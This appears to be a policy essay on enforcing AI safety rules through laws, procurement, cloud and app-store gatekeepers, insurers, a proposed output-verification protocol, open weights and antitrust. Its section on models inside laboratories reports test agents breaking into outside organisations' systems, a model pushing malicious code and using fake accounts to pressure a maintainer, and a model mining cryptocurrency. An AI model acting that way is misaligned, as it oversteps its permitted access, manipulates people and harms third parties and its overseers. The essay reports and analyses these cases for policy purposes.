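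Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. A draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other lawmakers want developers to be able to shut a model down when it poses a severe risk. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called in September for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. These are still proposals, and their chances may change after Democrats won both chambers in November.

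China has gone furthest towards a common test with a pass mark. A company must register a chatbot or similar service with the authorities before opening it to the public. Under a 2024 technical document, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and check at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer.

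China's system looks much more like a safety layer than the American laws do, because it has a shared procedure and an enforcer that can keep a product off the market. But the first risk on its list is content that violates "core socialist values", so the government can use the same test to refuse models that answer political questions freely as well as models that behave dangerously.

| Rule | Starting date | Who sets the method | What the authority can do |
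|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The developer, usually within steps set by the code of practice | Evaluate the model, fine the provider and ask it to withdraw the model |
| California | January 2026 | The developer | Seek a fine |
| New York | January 2027 | The developer | Seek a fine |
| Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The developer, with a yearly audit | Seek a fine |
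| US federal order | June 2026 | The government, using classified benchmarks | Test models that developers volunteer |
| Chinese registration | August 2023, with the detailed test from 2024 | A national standards committee | Refuse to let a service open |

### Governments as customers

A government can refuse to buy a product without passing a new law. It can write a safety test into the contract, demand records that other customers never see, and buy from someone else if the supplier fails. This approach worked for encryption on federal websites, though in that case the government was ordering its own agencies rather than suppliers.

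A large customer can punish an AI developer for keeping a safeguard as well as for lacking one. The US government has already attached conditions to its AI purchases, but not mainly for safety. A July 2025 order told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

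When the government refuses a model, it loses access to a useful tool, and only a few companies make the most capable models. An agency that wants the best tool for defending its networks will find it hard to reject two of those companies over a missing certificate.

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies rent out the chips that many developers use to train and run their models. They can close a customer's account, and they can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and where its network traffic goes. They usually can't see what people ask a model without looking at customers' private data.

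In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit because of how the unit was using them, but only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, not the contents of the customer's files.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models, but it did not finalise the rule before the administration changed. Without such a duty, a cloud company has weak reasons to refuse an unsafe developer. It would lose a customer that may spend billions of dollars, and that customer might go to a rival. Amazon and Google have also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be refusing a company it partly owns. The largest developers can also build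 their own data centres.

### App stores and model-hosting sites

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, a role a little like that of browser makers, but this gives them limited control over chatbots. A chatbot app mostly connects users to a model running on the developer's servers. The developer can replace that model overnight without submitting a new app, and people can also reach most chatbots through a browser.

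Apple's and Google's app stores remove apps with an obvious harmful purpose. In January 2026, after a watchdog group found about 100 listings for apps that could make fake nude pictures, the stores removed or suspended dozens of them. They are more cautious with large companies. The same month, three US senators asked them to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which had been producing sexualised pictures of real people, and neither store did so at the time. If Apple or Google removes a popular app, it loses commission, angers users and risks being accused of suppressing a competitor to its own AI products.

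Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to carry a model's files or require users to apply for access. Hugging Face has more than two million models, far too many to test thoroughly, and some of their makers advertise that they have removed safeguards. In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, to ban models designed to imitate real people. Card companies had earlier made shops adopt HTTPS. In both cases, the payment businesses had no part in the technology but had power because the sites needed their services.

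### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover an AI product, or charge more for it, until its maker passes a test. Some insurers now assess AI products before selling policies that cover their failures. But in late 2025 several others in the US asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and standard wording for such exclusions became available in January 2026.

An insurance exclusion can push a cautious customer to buy a safer product, but the customer can also accept the uninsured risk. No general law requires AI developers to have insurance, whereas most countries require it of drivers.

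Insurers also care less about the largest disasters than the public does. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The average yearly loss is $1 million. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's average loss is only $50,000, so it would not pay $200,000 for a test that removed the risk, even though the test would be worth five times that to society as a whole.

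### A checkpoint modelled on email

In August 2026, Justin Philip Flores, who runs the technology company Himalogic, proposed using the power of government buyers to spread a common technical check on AI output. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, he argues that laws in at least five US jurisdictions forbid certain harmful output but leave each provider to check itself. He wants a standard protocol at the point where a model's answers reach the user. It would verify which provider sent an answer, enforce a policy on whether to deliver it, and collect reports that build a reputation for each provider.

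His model is email. A fraudster can easily put a bank's address in the "From" line of a message, so engineers developed three standards that work together. The bank publishes a list of computers allowed to send its mail, signs each message, and tells recipients what to do with messages that fail the checks. Many senders ignored these standards for years. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders, and Google later reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year.

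Flores thinks governments could do what Google and Yahoo did, by requiring the protocol from any company that sells them AI services or runs one that children could access. He expects most other companies to adopt it once a large part of the market requires it. He has submitted a specification to the IETF and written open-source software that implements it. He discloses that he develops education technology and has a direct interest in this kind of infrastructure.

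The plan has a realistic enforcer and starts with part of the market, which addresses the bootstrapping problem. But the email standards only provide a yes-or-no check of whether a message came from the domain it names. Spam filters then estimate whether the message is unwanted. An AI protocol could likewise prove which provider an answer came from. Deciding whether the answer manipulates a child would still need a filter, and filters make errors and people disagree about what they should block.

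AI also differs from email in who receives the message. Google runs the user's mailbox, so it can inspect a message before the user sees it. A chatbot sends its answer straight to the user over TLS, which prevents anyone in between from reading it. The check would have to run at the provider, on the user's device, or at a gateway that both sides allow to decrypt the traffic. A government department or school could run such a gateway on its own network. For people at home, the provider would probably be checking itself again, though it would at least have to keep records in a common form.

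### Models inside the laboratory

A check at the point of delivery does not cover a model that its developer has not delivered. This gap became hard to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent using two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that models being tested had compromised the systems of three other organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and the evidence had been on Anthropic's servers for about three months without anyone looking at it.

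*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

Flores contrasts these delays with an earlier incident at Alibaba, in which a model under development began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business detected the unusual traffic. He also cites Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. Both facts support monitoring what leaves a laboratory's network. They give much less support to a protocol governing answers to customers, because the Anthropic models were running without the safeguards used on its public models.

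It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, but the developers had meant to keep their tests away from the real world. A narrow reading of the Act would leave the Commission without power over some of the most capable models during the months when their developers know least about them.

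The Illinois Act covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk. The rules for releases don't fill this gap, because the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill didn't count sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation as deployment.

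OpenAI has proposed a simpler duty. In September, Lehane wrote that companies should promptly notify the victim when a model, during development or testing, bypasses security controls without permission and then reads, changes or destroys protected data. The developer would still have to notice the break-in first, but the victim could then check the notice against its own records, much as a domain's owner can recognise a false certificate.

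### Weights that anyone can copy

The European Commission can ask a developer to recall an open-weight model, but the developer can't delete it from other people's computers. A hosting site can remove the files, though copies will remain elsewhere. A company that offers the model to the public as a service can still face a delivery check, so Flores's rule for services open to children would cover some uses of open-weight models.

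The web has a similar weakness, since anyone can write a browser that ignores bad certificates. This causes little trouble because such a browser mainly endangers its user. But someone may remove an AI model's safeguards in order to harm other people. An enforcer would have to act before the developer publishes the model, while the developer still controls the only copy.

That would heavily restrict models that have many good uses. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine it in ways that a closed service doesn't permit. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than capability, and that frontier safety rules should not become rules against them. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier. If they do, anyone will be able to download models with the abilities that now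 justify testing closed ones.

Thresholds based on training computation also miss efficient models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 was nonetheless among the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the model.

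### Developers in other countries

The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from China, where a Californian or European regulator can't inspect an office or easily collect a fine. A regulator can still restrict access to a foreign company's service. Italy's privacy authority ordered DeepSeek blocked in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea stopped new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Both disputes concerned personal data rather than dangerous abilities, and people in both countries could still download the model weights.

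China's test doesn't close this gap. Its registration rule covers services offered to the public in China and exempts research and products that are not available there. A Chinese developer can therefore pass the test at home and publish a model that people abroad then alter. US procurement conditions have little effect either, because a company that never expected to sell to the US government loses nothing by ignoring them.

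One alternative is to reward countries for joining a common system. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes chief executive Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow them access to advanced AI. This could attract countries without leading developers of their own. China has its own models and would have less reason to join a forum run by its main rival. The EU is instead seeking an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

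### The antitrust suit

If governments can't or won't refuse dangerous models, leading developers could agree not to build or release them, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development.

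Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, which is the legal difficulty for the subscribers. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. But competitors who privately agreed on how fast to improve their products would be limiting what customers can buy, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Nine days before the suit, Lehane had called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for leading laboratories to start work on voluntary standards with or without government support.

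Technical standards are usually safer legally, but a legitimate stated purpose does not by itself protect them from antitrust law. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code, and the proposal to allow it lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from antitrust law. An AI standard that happened to exclude open-weight models could lead to a similar case if companies competing with those models had written it.

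The web's standards bodies take antitrust risk into account. The CA/Browser Forum reads an antitrust statement at its meetings, and each browser maker decides separately which authorities to trust. AI companies could do the same by agreeing openly on how to measure a danger while each decides alone how to respond to the result. This approach works much better for a common test than for a common pause, because any company that continued could take customers from competitors that paused.

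Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal mandate would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company can obey the law without an agreement with its competitors.

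### The case against a mandate

The most serious objection to a mandate is that nobody yet knows what to require. Reliable tests are hard to build, and the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement even on which risks matter most. A legislature that picks a test now may force companies to spend years passing a bad one. Governments mandated OSI, a network standard, before it worked well, and export rules created weak encryption modes that endangered users long after the rules had ended. Europe has already had to delay its high-risk AI rules, partly for lack of standards, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

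This is a strong argument against a detailed technical mandate, but a weaker one against duties that don't depend on a perfect test. A developer can keep network logs, notify the victims of a break-in and let an auditor see its records without settling how to measure a model's honesty. Lawmakers can also require evidence and leave the method to a standard that experts revise. The danger is that developers then use whatever method they prefer, as under the American state laws.

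People who object on behalf of small firms usually cite cost. An audit and its paperwork costing $1 million would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 10% from one earning $10 million. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the paperwork, and Lehane argues that start-ups would then spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety. The three states limit this burden by using a revenue threshold and copying much of one another's text. Illinois also lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state accepts one.

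Rules may still protect the companies already ahead. Large developers can afford lawyers, help write standards through bodies such as the Appia Foundation, and support requirements they already meet. OpenAI's support for regulation therefore deserves some suspicion. Lehane replies that frontier laboratories already set most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. He also wants to exempt start-ups and developers far from the frontier.

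Whether a mandate entrenches the leaders therefore depends mostly on who must comply and who writes the test. A duty that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue adds costs for the leaders but not for their smaller challengers. But it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. If lawmakers close that gap by basing the duty on a model's abilities, they will need tests that small companies can afford.
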